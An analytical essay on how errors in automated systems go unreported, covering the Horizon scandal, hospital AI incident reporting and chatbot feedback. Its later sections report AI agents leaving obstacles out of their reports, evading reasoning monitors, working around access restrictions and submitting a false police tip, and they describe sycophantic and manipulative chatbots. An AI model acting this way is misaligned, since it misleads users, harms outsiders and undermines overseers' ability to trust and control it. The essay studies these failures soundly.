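English law made it harder for operators to defend themselves. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a prosecutor who relied on a computer document had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission recommended repealing the section, and the repeal took effect in 2000. Courts in England and Wales now presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums this up as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise. If a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must then prove that it was working correctly.

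An operator could seldom get that far, because the evidence of a fault was in Fujitsu's records. She had to know roughly which bug to look for before she could ask the court for the right records. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Yorkshire, phoned for help 91 times about his shortfalls and could not afford a lawyer when the Post Office sued him. In 2007, the High Court found that Horizon had been working properly and ordered him to repay about £26,000. He also had to pay the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000, which bankrupted him. Misra had a computer expert and still lost, because he could examine only what the Post Office and Fujitsu disclosed.

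A system's general reliability is weak evidence in a disputed case, because the court sees only accounts with a large unexplained shortfall. To illustrate with invented error and theft rates, suppose 11,000 branches balance their accounts monthly, making 132,000 sets of accounts a year. If bugs create a large false shortfall in one set out of 1,000, and theft creates a real one in one out of 2,000, there will be 132 false shortfalls and 66 real ones. Two thirds of the operators with a large shortfall would be innocent, although Horizon was right 99.9% of the time.

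The Post Office had supported the repeal of section 69. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* says the Post Office wanted to make its prosecutions easier, while Computer Weekly calls the effect on branch operators unintended. The consultation took place in 1995, before any branch used Horizon, so the Post Office can't have been trying to protect that particular system from scrutiny.

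It is also uncertain how much section 69 would have helped. Courts had accepted fairly limited proof under it. In a 1993 shoplifting case, the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills were working. Fujitsu's employees would presumably have vouched for Horizon, as several did anyway. The government has argued, according to DIGIT, that the miscarriages of justice came from deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence, which a different presumption would not prevent. Still, a prosecutor required to prove that Horizon worked would have had to ask Fujitsu about the system's faults, and defence lawyers would have had an obvious reason to request the error log.

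Successive governments resisted change because almost every criminal case now involves some computer evidence. From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice consulted on the presumption. It proposed limiting any reform to evidence generated by software, including AI outputs, and leaving out text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69, arguing that a lone defendant, or even a group, would struggle to detect hidden flaws (Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026)). She withdrew the amendment and returned with a revised version in March.

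After meeting the minister, Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the operators for years, thought she preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. He told the Lords that, by the minister's own account, France, Germany and India set stricter conditions for computer evidence, and that their courts had not "ground to a halt" (Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Debates between Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom and Baroness Chakrabarti* (2026)). The committee that writes the rules discussed a draft on 1 May. Members worried about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026)). They approved the draft for ministers to discuss with the peers. It was meant to improve compliance with existing laws on hearsay and machine-generated statements, so it would probably leave the presumption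 in place.

### Pooling the cases

Journalists helped the operators find one another. Computer Weekly published the stories of seven operators in 2009, and Bates and others then formed a campaign group. Under pressure from Arbuthnot and other members of Parliament, the Post Office hired Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants, in 2012. A year later the firm reported that the Post Office had told it about two bugs, which had affected 76 branches. The Post Office ended Second Sight's work in 2015, and the operators went to court.

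In March 2017, the High Court allowed the claims to proceed as group litigation, in which one judge manages many similar cases and decides the questions they share. *Bates v Post Office* eventually had 555 claimants. The group attracted outside funding, which allowed the claimants to pay for specialist lawyers and a computer expert, and to insist on seeing Fujitsu's records. The number of claimants alone would not have proved much, because across thousands of branches over nearly two decades, hundreds of operators would have had shortfalls even with perfect software, as people miscount cash and some steal.

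The Post Office's lawyers at first questioned whether the known error log existed or was relevant. Once the two sides' experts could search it alongside the incident records, they agreed there was strong evidence of 12 to 29 bugs that had caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts. This evidence linked the operators' complaints to faults that engineers had recorded at the time. A single operator would have had trouble finding the entry for her bug among thousands, even if she had known to ask.

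The Post Office fought the case hard, and during the Horizon trial it asked the judge, Fraser, to step down. Lord Beamish, a longstanding campaigner, said in the March debate that it had spent over £100 million in total on its defence (Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026)). The Post Office settled for about £58 million in December 2019, days before Fraser's ruling. Legal and funding costs took most of this, leaving the claimants with roughly £20,000 each.

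The settlement also meant that no court decided how much of each claimant's shortfall had come from a bug. Fraser had ruled on what Horizon could do, but the operators still needed other courts to clear their names. In April 2021, the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions. Progress was slow until January 2024, when ITV broadcast a drama about Bates that prompted a public outcry and led more operators to come forward. That May, more than 20 years after Bates's first calls to the helpline, Parliament passed a law overturning hundreds of convictions at once.

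Operators who used Capture, an accounting program in some branches before Horizon, are now going through the same process. Beamish said the Post Office initially had no information about Capture, so campaigners and former users pieced together how it worked. In March 2026, the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal.

### How far the case applies to AI

Several of Horizon's problems could recur with AI. A nurse or caseworker who reports a strange output may hear that the system works well elsewhere, and may have no contact with colleagues at other sites who have seen the same thing. The supplier often holds the records, as applicants suing Workday over its hiring software have found. In the March debate, Baroness Kidron asked how someone harmed by a faulty system would make their case without access to it, and linked the presumption to AI systems that produce plausible but false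 information.

AI errors can be harder to prove than Horizon's, though. Horizon was deterministic, so the same key presses under the same conditions would produce the same duplicate entry. Identifying those conditions could take years, but once Fujitsu understood the Dalmellington bug, it could fix the code and search its records for every pouch that had been entered twice. A chatbot usually generates its words partly at random, so it may not repeat an error when asked the same question again, and the supplier may have replaced the model in the meantime. The supplier can often reproduce the output if it has kept the input, the exact version of the model and its settings. Even then, there may be no single faulty instruction to fix and nothing like a duplicated barcode to identify the other people affected.

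Horizon's errors were also easier to recognise. The operator in Dalmellington could count £8,000 and know that the figure on the screen was wrong. Someone an AI system rates as a high fraud risk has nothing similar to count. Pooling many such cases might show that the system is wrong too often, or more often for one group, but not which ratings were wrong.

Section 69 is a poor model for AI evidence because it required proof that the computer was "operating properly". A model that is right in 97% of cases may be working as its developers intended when it errs in the other 3%. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, consider both the old rule and the presumption outdated because the criminal justice system increasingly relies on models whose outputs are only probable. A court would need to know how often the model errs in cases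 like the defendant's.

Some users of AI have an advantage over the branch operators. Anyone with access to a public chatbot can ask it the same question 50 times, count the wrong answers and publish the results for others to check. The operators could not have tested Horizon this way from their branches.

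## How hospital staff notice and report AI errors

When branch operators reported errors in Horizon, the Post Office treated them as suspects. Hospitals ask staff to report mistakes and employ people to study the reports, so AI errors should appear often in their records if they are common and staff recognise them. So far, few have appeared. Health facilities in Pennsylvania filed more than 300,000 reports in 2024, according to Betsy Lehman Center's *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data*, an interview with the official who oversees their analysis. The Patient Safety Authority's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (2025) describes a preliminary search of the state's database that found "very few" reports listing AI as a cause or contributing factor.

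AI tools may cause few problems. Staff may also miss errors, not realise that AI was involved, or correct them without telling anyone.

### Incident reports and the FDA's device database

Hospital staff who suspect a mistake can file an incident report with their hospital. Pennsylvania also requires facilities to send these reports to the state, and, unusually, the requirement covers events that did no harm. About 4% of these reports involve a death or an unexpected injury that needed further treatment. Staff should also report near misses, which are mistakes caught before they reach the patient.

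The Authority wants each report to give the contributing factors and the outcome. It now also asks staff to write "AI" and the software's name in their description, because its analysts may not otherwise realise that AI was involved.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports about medical devices in a database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reporting rules. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they recurred. Importers and facilities such as hospitals must also report certain events, while individual doctors, nurses and patients may do so voluntarily. According to *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, a report contains the device's name and maker, the dates, the type of event, a description and the manufacturer's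 comments.

Hospital staff file very few of these reports themselves. According to *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024*, health facilities submit about 0.5% of the FDA's reports on devices of all kinds, and voluntary reporters submit about 0.7%. A nurse's observation will therefore usually reach the FDA only if the manufacturer hears about it and decides it has to be reported.

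Neither channel reliably records whether AI was involved. Ong, Kale and colleagues found that most regulators' databases don't mark devices as using AI (*Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The FDA keeps a separate list of AI devices, which researchers have to match with the reports. Software that the FDA doesn't regulate as a medical device falls outside its database.

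Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, is adding a box to its safety event form for staff to tick if an algorithm was involved, and MedStar Health has a similar option, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). A Medicare quality programme lists adding such a field among its activities for 2026. But the programme counts events involving any electronic tool that supports clinical decisions as AI events, according to MDinteractive's *2026 MIPS IA_PSPA_34*, so the new field will also record errors by ordinary software.

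### What the device reports contain

Babic and colleagues found 943 FDA reports from 2010 to 2023 on devices that use AI. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microorganisms and a home blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. This doesn't show that either is unusually bad, because nobody knows how often people used each device, and the two manufacturers may have been more diligent about reporting. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which used a different sample, counted 489 reports on only 36 devices, about 5% of the devices it examined.

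Many safety reports about AI devices have little to do with the algorithm. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 such reports and judged that AI had potentially contributed to 108 of the events (25%). Another 148 reports (34%) contained too little information to tell. AI could therefore have played a part in as many as 60% of the events, or in far fewer than 25%, since its role in the 108 was only a possibility.

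Babic and colleagues found that reports on AI devices were also less complete than reports on medical devices in general:

| Missing information | AI devices | Medical devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The gap may be due more to the products that dominate the sample than to AI. The glucose monitor is sold directly to consumers, and its manufacturer noted that some users did not answer its questions.

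Reports can also link a device to harm it didn't cause. Both deaths in the sample involved users of the glucose monitor, but according to the reports, neither was related to the device. In another case, a heart analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later had serious chest pain and needed an urgent procedure. The manufacturer, HeartFlow, reported this as an injury and then concluded that a human analyst had made the mistake. Manufacturers investigate their own products, so outsiders have little way to check such conclusions.

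The same uncertainty makes the reports hard to use as evidence against a manufacturer. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes reports and lawsuits about TruDi, a surgical navigation system with AI features. Its owner, Integra LifeSciences, said the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the system or its AI to any injury. Integra has an obvious interest in saying so, but it is right that a report doesn't establish a cause.

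Recalls give a rough idea of how many device problems the reports miss. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices, 43 of which had been recalled. They looked for each device in the FDA's reports and in manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries. They found nothing in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices.

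Half of the 16 devices that appeared in both the reports and the notices had been recalled, compared with 2.7% of those that appeared in neither. But a regulator that waited for a report or notice would have missed about half of the recalled devices. Some of these recalls may have followed the manufacturer's own tests, which don't require a user to notice a problem, and a search by device name can overlook a report.

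### Why incident reports may flatter AI

Most of the AI-related reports that the Patient Safety Authority examined credited AI with preventing or detecting a problem. In many, a radiologist had missed something important on a scan and AI had found it. Others involved software that predicts when a patient at risk of falling is about to get out of bed. It often alerted staff correctly, but they could not reach the patient in time. In the few reports where AI had contributed to the problem, it had misread an image, or a new program had produced so many notifications that staff were slow to find an urgent one.

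This doesn't show that AI corrects people more often than they correct it. Staff know to report a missed fracture, which is a familiar kind of mistake, but it is less clear whether they should report a bad AI suggestion that a doctor rejected. Rebecca Jones, the Pennsylvania official, asked whether that should count as an event, and thought many clinicians might see it as an expected part of working with AI. If so, the database includes the errors AI catches but leaves out the AI errors doctors catch. When both miss the same fracture, there may be no report until the patient comes back in pain, if anyone files one at all.

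Staff may also fail to connect a problem with AI. The Authority notes that people don't always know a device uses AI. Raj Ratwani, who directs a centre at MedStar that studies how people work with technology, called his own hospital group's reporting option "a weak solution" because staff may attribute an AI error to something else.

Even safety specialists often don't know whether they have encountered an AI error. In August 2026 ECRI, a non-profit that investigates problems with medical technology, published a survey of 124 people, mostly responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the previous year, 31% had encountered an AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% didn't know. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is small, and people who had seen a problem may have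 been more likely to answer it. Even so, that number is surprising given how few such errors appear in Pennsylvania's database.

### Reports of human errors

Staff also leave most human errors out of official reports. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* cites research showing that over 95% of the adverse events documented in medical records never enter official reports, even though someone had noticed enough to document them. So reports of AI errors would likely be few even if staff treated these errors exactly like any others.

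None of the counts of AI reports compares them with reports of similar errors by people. The comparison of missing information comes closest, but it compares AI devices with other devices. In a direct test, independent reviewers would first have to find scans that AI or radiologists had misread, as in the test outlined earlier. Researchers would then match the two groups by how serious the mistakes were and compare what share of each had led to an incident report.

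### Automation bias

Staff have to doubt a wrong output before they can report it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output despite evidence against it, or to stop looking for other evidence. Researchers first documented it in fields such as aviation.

*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a randomised study in which 457 clinicians made diagnoses with AI help. When the AI was systematically biased, their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. Showing them which parts of the image had influenced the AI did not significantly reduce this loss. In a simulation Ratwani described, doctors answered patients' messages using AI-written drafts, and 75% missed an error in the draft. Ratwani said people are generally bad at watching for occasional mistakes, so having a doctor check the output isn't always a safeguard.

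Clinicians in real practice also let errors through. Reviewers examined 1,469 consultations at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya where clinicians had an AI adviser, and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them. 
Sixty-seven of these recommendations appeared in the final notes, so the clinicians kept out about 42% of the harmful advice, presumably in some cases because they recognised it as wrong. The AI also removed an existing risk in 118 consultations, and a later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed. Clinicians can miss many of an AI system's errors without patients being worse off overall, if the system prevents about as many errors as they miss.

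These results don't show that people trust a machine more than they would trust a colleague. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments on this question in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, though none with clinicians. Participants received a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that it came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The researchers did not find in any of the experiments that people deferred more to the algorithm.

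The third group were civil servants, who took part shortly after a scandal over the Dutch tax authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm. That could have made them warier, but the two earlier experiments with ordinary citizens had the same result. The findings are compatible with the fall in clinicians' accuracy, because wrong advice from a respected consultant might mislead a doctor just as badly. AI would still change how many errors go unnoticed if doctors receive its advice on every patient but a consultant's advice on only a few.

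Clinicians can also trust AI too little. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite evidence that clinicians accept fewer alerts as repeated notifications increase. A doctor who has learned to dismiss alerts will reject some correct ones along with the wrong ones, and is unlikely to report either.

### Errors that look like normal operation

A case that did not involve AI, described in the Authority's newsletter, shows how easily staff can miss a silent failure. At about 10 p.m. one Sunday, a nurse realised that her pager wasn't receiving alarms for a patient with an irregular heartbeat, although it had worked three hours earlier. She sent test messages to the other pagers on her unit and none of them worked. The fault affected the whole hospital, but no other unit had reported it. Nobody there had noticed, because a working pager is also silent when all the patients are well.

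Staff face the same problem when AI overlooks a tumour, because its output looks just like a correct all-clear. The nurse could at least send a test message, but a doctor would need a second reading of the scan to catch the error. If she ordered one for every patient, the hospital would save little by using AI.

Some errors aren't visible in any single case. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates an 80% chance of a disease for each of 100 patients, when only 30 of them have it. The device greatly overstates the risk, but any one of the 70 healthy patients could be among the 20 who would be healthy even if the estimate were accurate. A doctor who sees a few of them has nothing definite to report. Finding the error requires comparing predictions with outcomes for the whole group, and neither incident forms nor FDA reports are set up for that.

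Staff may also notice that a tool works poorly but not report it. In another of their examples, emergency doctors find a triage tool unhelpful and start ignoring it. They have no injury or malfunction to report, so the manufacturer and the FDA may never learn that the product doesn't work.

### AI note-taking tools

Hospitals increasingly use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the medical note for the doctor to check and sign. Respondents to ECRI's survey encountered AI scribes more often than any other AI tool. Ratwani said that MedStar's evaluations had found multiple errors in each patient encounter. Some drafts left out critical information, and others included things that didn't belong. He did not say how many of these errors could have harmed a patient.

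Doctors who check an AI scribe's draft note can probably spot an invented symptom more easily than a missing one, because an omission leaves nothing on the page to question. They have to check the draft soon, while they still remember the conversation. Another doctor who reads the note a month later can't tell that the patient mentioned an allergy if the scribe left it out. Patients who read their notes might catch some of these errors, since they know what they said.

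A doctor who corrects an AI draft has caught a mistake before it could affect care, which arguably makes the mistake a near miss under Pennsylvania's definition. But she probably thinks of the correction as editing, and if drafts routinely contain several errors, filing an incident report for each would be impractical. Duke has opened a separate inbox for AI problems that aren't safety events, and doctors might report some of these errors there.

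Researchers don't always record corrections either. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, an October 2026 review, covers 11 studies of tools that advise doctors. None of the studies reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it.

Even if doctors did report some of their corrections, the totals would be easy to misread. Suppose AI drafts contain 1,000 errors, doctors miss 75% of them, as in the simulation with patients' messages, and they report 5% of those they catch (an invented figure). They would correct 250 errors, report about 12 of them and miss 750. If training then helped them catch half of the errors, reports would double to 25, while uncorrected errors would fall by a third to 500. Similarly, Jones thinks Pennsylvania's figures have risen mostly because staff recognise and report more events.

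A hospital could have software compare each AI draft with the note the doctor signed. This would count her edits without adding to her work, although some would be matters of style. To find the errors she missed, somebody would have to check a sample of signed notes against recordings of the consultations.

### Liability and the incentive to report

Doctors may also worry about what a report would reveal. A doctor who reports that AI overlooked a fracture and that she accepted its reading also records her own mistake. Overriding the AI carries a different risk, because if she is wrong, the patient's lawyer can point to a correct warning that she dismissed. A doctor who fears the second risk more may defer to the AI despite her doubts, and errors she might have caught would then reach the patient.

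Much depends on how juries would see these choices. In the US survey by Treyger and colleagues, most respondents thought humans were more accurate than AI, which might make jurors sympathetic to a doctor who trusted her own judgement. But the survey asked about hiring and benefits, and jurors may be less sympathetic once they learn that the AI was right in the case they are deciding.

Hospitals and their suppliers have their own incentives. Ratwani said that electronic health record vendors typically have contracts that protect them from liability and leave it with the hospital. He saw the same thing happening with AI as states pass rules that put the burden on health providers. In October 2026 the American Medical Association proposed a framework that divides liability among doctors, developers and health systems, and it also opposed the contract clauses that shield vendors (Bruce 2026,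 *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

Shared liability could improve the records. A hospital that bears all the cost gains little by documenting that the software was at fault, but if the vendor had to pay part, the hospital would want to record which version of the AI it used and what it output. The vendor would have more reason to look for errors before they harmed anyone, but also more reason to dispute each report, and the missing details in the FDA's database would make that easy.

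Confidential reporting avoids some of these conflicts. In August 2026, ECRI extended its reporting network, which has collected reports of problems with medical technology since 1972, to cover AI errors and near misses. The service is free and confidential, and ECRI investigates each report and tells the sender what it found. It can also warn manufacturers and other hospitals, so a nurse who reports a strange output may learn whether others have seen it.

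## User feedback on chatbots and AI agents

Chatbots usually offer thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which take a second to press but convey much less than a hospital incident form, which asks staff to describe what went wrong. Developers use these ratings to look for faults and to train new models, but training on ratings can teach a model to favor pleasing answers over correct ones.

A chatbot's answer is rarely a formal decision about anyone, so there is usually nothing to appeal. It can still affect whether someone gets a remedy, since many people in the Legal Ombudsman's survey said AI had swayed them against complaining. Anyone who dropped a valid complaint because of bad advice may never have learned that the advice was bad, so they had no reason to press thumbs-down.

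### The signals a developer receives

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company had to withdraw a ChatGPT update, explains how OpenAI uses feedback. Once a new model has passed the company's own checks, a small number of users try it in an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two side-by-side answers people prefer, and usage patterns. Developers can also track retention, the share of users who come back. Some users write to the company about a problem, while others post screenshots on social media or go to a regulator or journalist.

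These signals are easy to misread. Someone who picks the better of two answers may be choosing between two wrong ones. High retention could mean that a chatbot is useful or that people have come to depend on it. Users can explain exactly what was wrong in a written complaint, but many won't write one when they can ask the question again.

In its account, OpenAI doesn't report what share of conversations users rate or which users rate them. An example with invented figures shows why this matters. Suppose users have a million conversations, 10,000 of which contain a serious falsehood. Users notice 20% of the falsehoods, and 5% of those who notice press thumbs-down, which produces 100 negative ratings. In the other 990,000 conversations, 3% of users dislike something else, such as the tone, and 5% of them press thumbs-down, which produces 1,485 more. About 6% of the negative ratings concern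 a serious falsehood, and 9,900 conversations with a serious falsehood get no negative rating. If the next model is more convincing and users notice only 10% of its falsehoods, the 100 ratings for falsehoods fall to 50 even though the model is no more accurate.

### Errors that users can and cannot see

Users notice some chatbot errors at once, such as code that crashes or a 600-word response when they asked for 200. Ratings probably work fairly well for errors like these. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because a user can be as pleased with a convincing wrong answer as with a correct one.

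People often ask a chatbot about things they don't know. A tenant who asks how much notice her landlord must give can't tell whether the answer is right by reading it, and automation bias may make her less likely to check. If a lawyer tells her a month later that the answer was wrong, she probably won't go back and rate the conversation.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results on hallucinations, or false statements that a model presents as fact, in cases that users had flagged. A developer can use these cases to check whether a later model still gets them wrong. But they include only falsehoods that someone noticed, so a model could do better on them while making just as many unnoticed mistakes.

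Users may recognise flattery but not report it because they like it. They can easily miss an omission, such as an allergy that an AI scribe fails to record. When a chatbot's answer or an agent's action harms someone else, the user rating it may be satisfied.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

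The fault came from how OpenAI had trained the model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

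OpenAI did not publish the weight it gave each signal, but invented scores show how such a change can matter. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 7 points and a flattering one 5, while the signal based on users' ratings gives them 6 and 9. If users' ratings count for 10% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, by 6.9 to 5.4. If they count for half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7 to 6.5, and training pushes the model towards flattery. In this example, the flattering answer scores higher whenever the ratings count for more than 40%.

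Before launch, automated tests of the model's behaviour were generally positive, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no launch test that measured it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy as the problem and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI launched the update despite these concerns because users had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

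The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it partly measured how highly users rated the model's answers, and training had already rewarded the model for the kind of answers that users rate highly. A good score could just mean that the training had worked.

The testers had noticed a real problem, though this is easier to see in hindsight. They may feel slightly uneasy about many updates that turn out to be harmless, and OpenAI doesn't say how often it has overruled them without trouble. Still, their unease was evidence from people who knew how the model was supposed to behave, and it didn't depend on whether users enjoyed the answers.

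OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Users had also been posting examples of its flattery online. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. User feedback, which had helped cause the fault, also helped expose it. The public examples may have been more useful than the ratings because people who were not being flattered could judge them.

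OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over problems such as deception even when A/B tests look good. Long-term satisfaction is a better guide than short-term feedback if people eventually discover that an answer was bad, but it is little help with mistakes they never notice.

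Human advisers flatter people too, and a firm that pays its staff by customer ratings will probably get more flattery, but its advisers won't all change their manner on the same day. OpenAI's update changed ChatGPT for a very large number of people within two days, which made the fault more serious and easier to notice. It was also easier to reverse than a habit shared by thousands of employees.

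### Earlier warnings about training on approval

Users' approval can be a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people comparing answers sometimes chose a convincingly written one that matched the user's views over a correct one.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. Further safety training and using another model to filter out bad answers helped in some settings, but in others the manipulation became subtler.

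Average ratings would hardly reveal such a problem, and testers could easily miss it. If 50 testers were a random sample of these users, there would be a 36% chance that none of them was vulnerable (0.98 to the power of 50). Professional testers are probably harder to manipulate than most people, so the real chance of missing the problem would be higher. The experiment shows that a chatbot can treat most people well and still learn to exploit a few, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real users.

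### Users who approve of potentially harmful conversations

Anthropic has since looked for similar problems in real use of its chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a method designed to protect users' privacy to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will distort a user's view of reality, lead them to value judgements that aren't really their own, or get them to act against their values.

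*Who's in Charge?* reports severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, which would be fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. They were much more common in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. If a service had 100 million conversations a day, even a rate of one in 2,000 would mean 50,000 severe cases daily.

Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, according to The Decoder. The share was below average when there were signs that users had adopted the chatbot's judgements or acted against their own values, for example when they later expressed regret. However, users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations favourably. This is what one would expect if people mark an answer down only once they realise it has harmed them, as when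 they regret sending a message that Claude wrote. Users who still believe a false story have not noticed the mistake.

These ratings don't prove that users liked the harmful parts of the conversations. People may be more likely to press thumbs-up after a long talk about their marriage than after a question about a spreadsheet, whatever the quality of the advice. Users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. The study measured risk from the text of conversations, so in most cases it could not establish what users did afterwards. It also didn't include a group who took the same problems to a friend or a therapist, so it can't show whether people are more likely to approve of bad advice when it comes from AI.

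Retention would be as misleading as ratings for some of these users, because their repeated use would look like high satisfaction. The Decoder describes people who consulted Claude compulsively about medical, legal, parenting and relationship questions, over 40 to more than 300 exchanges. One asked, "should I shower or eat first?" They were distressed about message limits and about losing their conversations.

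### Agents that leave out what went wrong

An AI agent may carry out a task in many steps, such as searching for files, running code and filling in forms, but the user may see only its final report. Suppose a manager asks an agent to add up sales from 12 regional files and one is missing. If the agent adds up the other 11 and doesn't mention the missing file, the manager gets a total with no sign that it is wrong.

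In November 2026, OpenAI released two models for this kind of work, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports OpenAI's finding that both performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, this happened in two tests, with obstacles such as a missing file. The company says instructions it has added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

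OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) uses the heading "Blocker Deception" for one of its tests. Whether the model meant to deceive anyone makes little difference to a user, such as a manager, who ends up with the wrong total.

User ratings could easily make this problem worse. Suppose an agent runs into an obstacle in 100 of 1,000 tasks and reports every one, and half of the affected users press thumbs-down, giving it 50 negative ratings. A second agent meets the same obstacles but reports only 40. Half of the users it tells press thumbs-down, as do ten others who discover an omission themselves, so it gets 30 negative ratings. That is 40% fewer, but 50 of its users are relying on incomplete work that they believe is finished. These figures are invented, but any developer that rewards agents for satisfied users has to deal with the same incentive to leave out obstacles.

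Employees also leave bad news out of reports, but their colleagues often know what happened and may mention it. The nearest equivalent for an agent is the record of its steps, which few users will read in full. Developers can use software to monitor those steps and the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. This helps, but OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. Mowshowitz thinks monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, at least for now.

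### People who never chose to use the AI

Chatbots can harm people outside the conversation. Sharma and colleagues found a pattern of conversations in which Claude passed definite moral judgements on people who weren't there. For example, a woman who asks a chatbot whether her husband is manipulating her gives only her side, and he can't correct or rate the answer. He may learn of it only when she acts on it.

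Agents can affect outsiders more directly. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in a form and suggested that it might have information about one of the cases.

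The police did not know about the submission until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after it was made. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The spam filter had correctly blocked a bogus tip, but as a result no detective had reason to ask where it came from. If the tip had got through, an investigator might have spent hours on it and blamed a prankster. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports the police's complaint that Anthropic had not told them for months.

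To contest an agent's action, outsiders have to realise that something is wrong, work out that an AI system was responsible, identify the company behind it and find someone there who will listen. Public schemes for reporting AI flaws might help at the end of this process, but not with noticing the problem. A murder victim's family could have been badly hurt by a false lead, yet they had no Anthropic account and no feedback button to use.

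Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases from the company's tests and internal use of Claude. In some, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In others, it got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. The company classes most of the cases as forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task.

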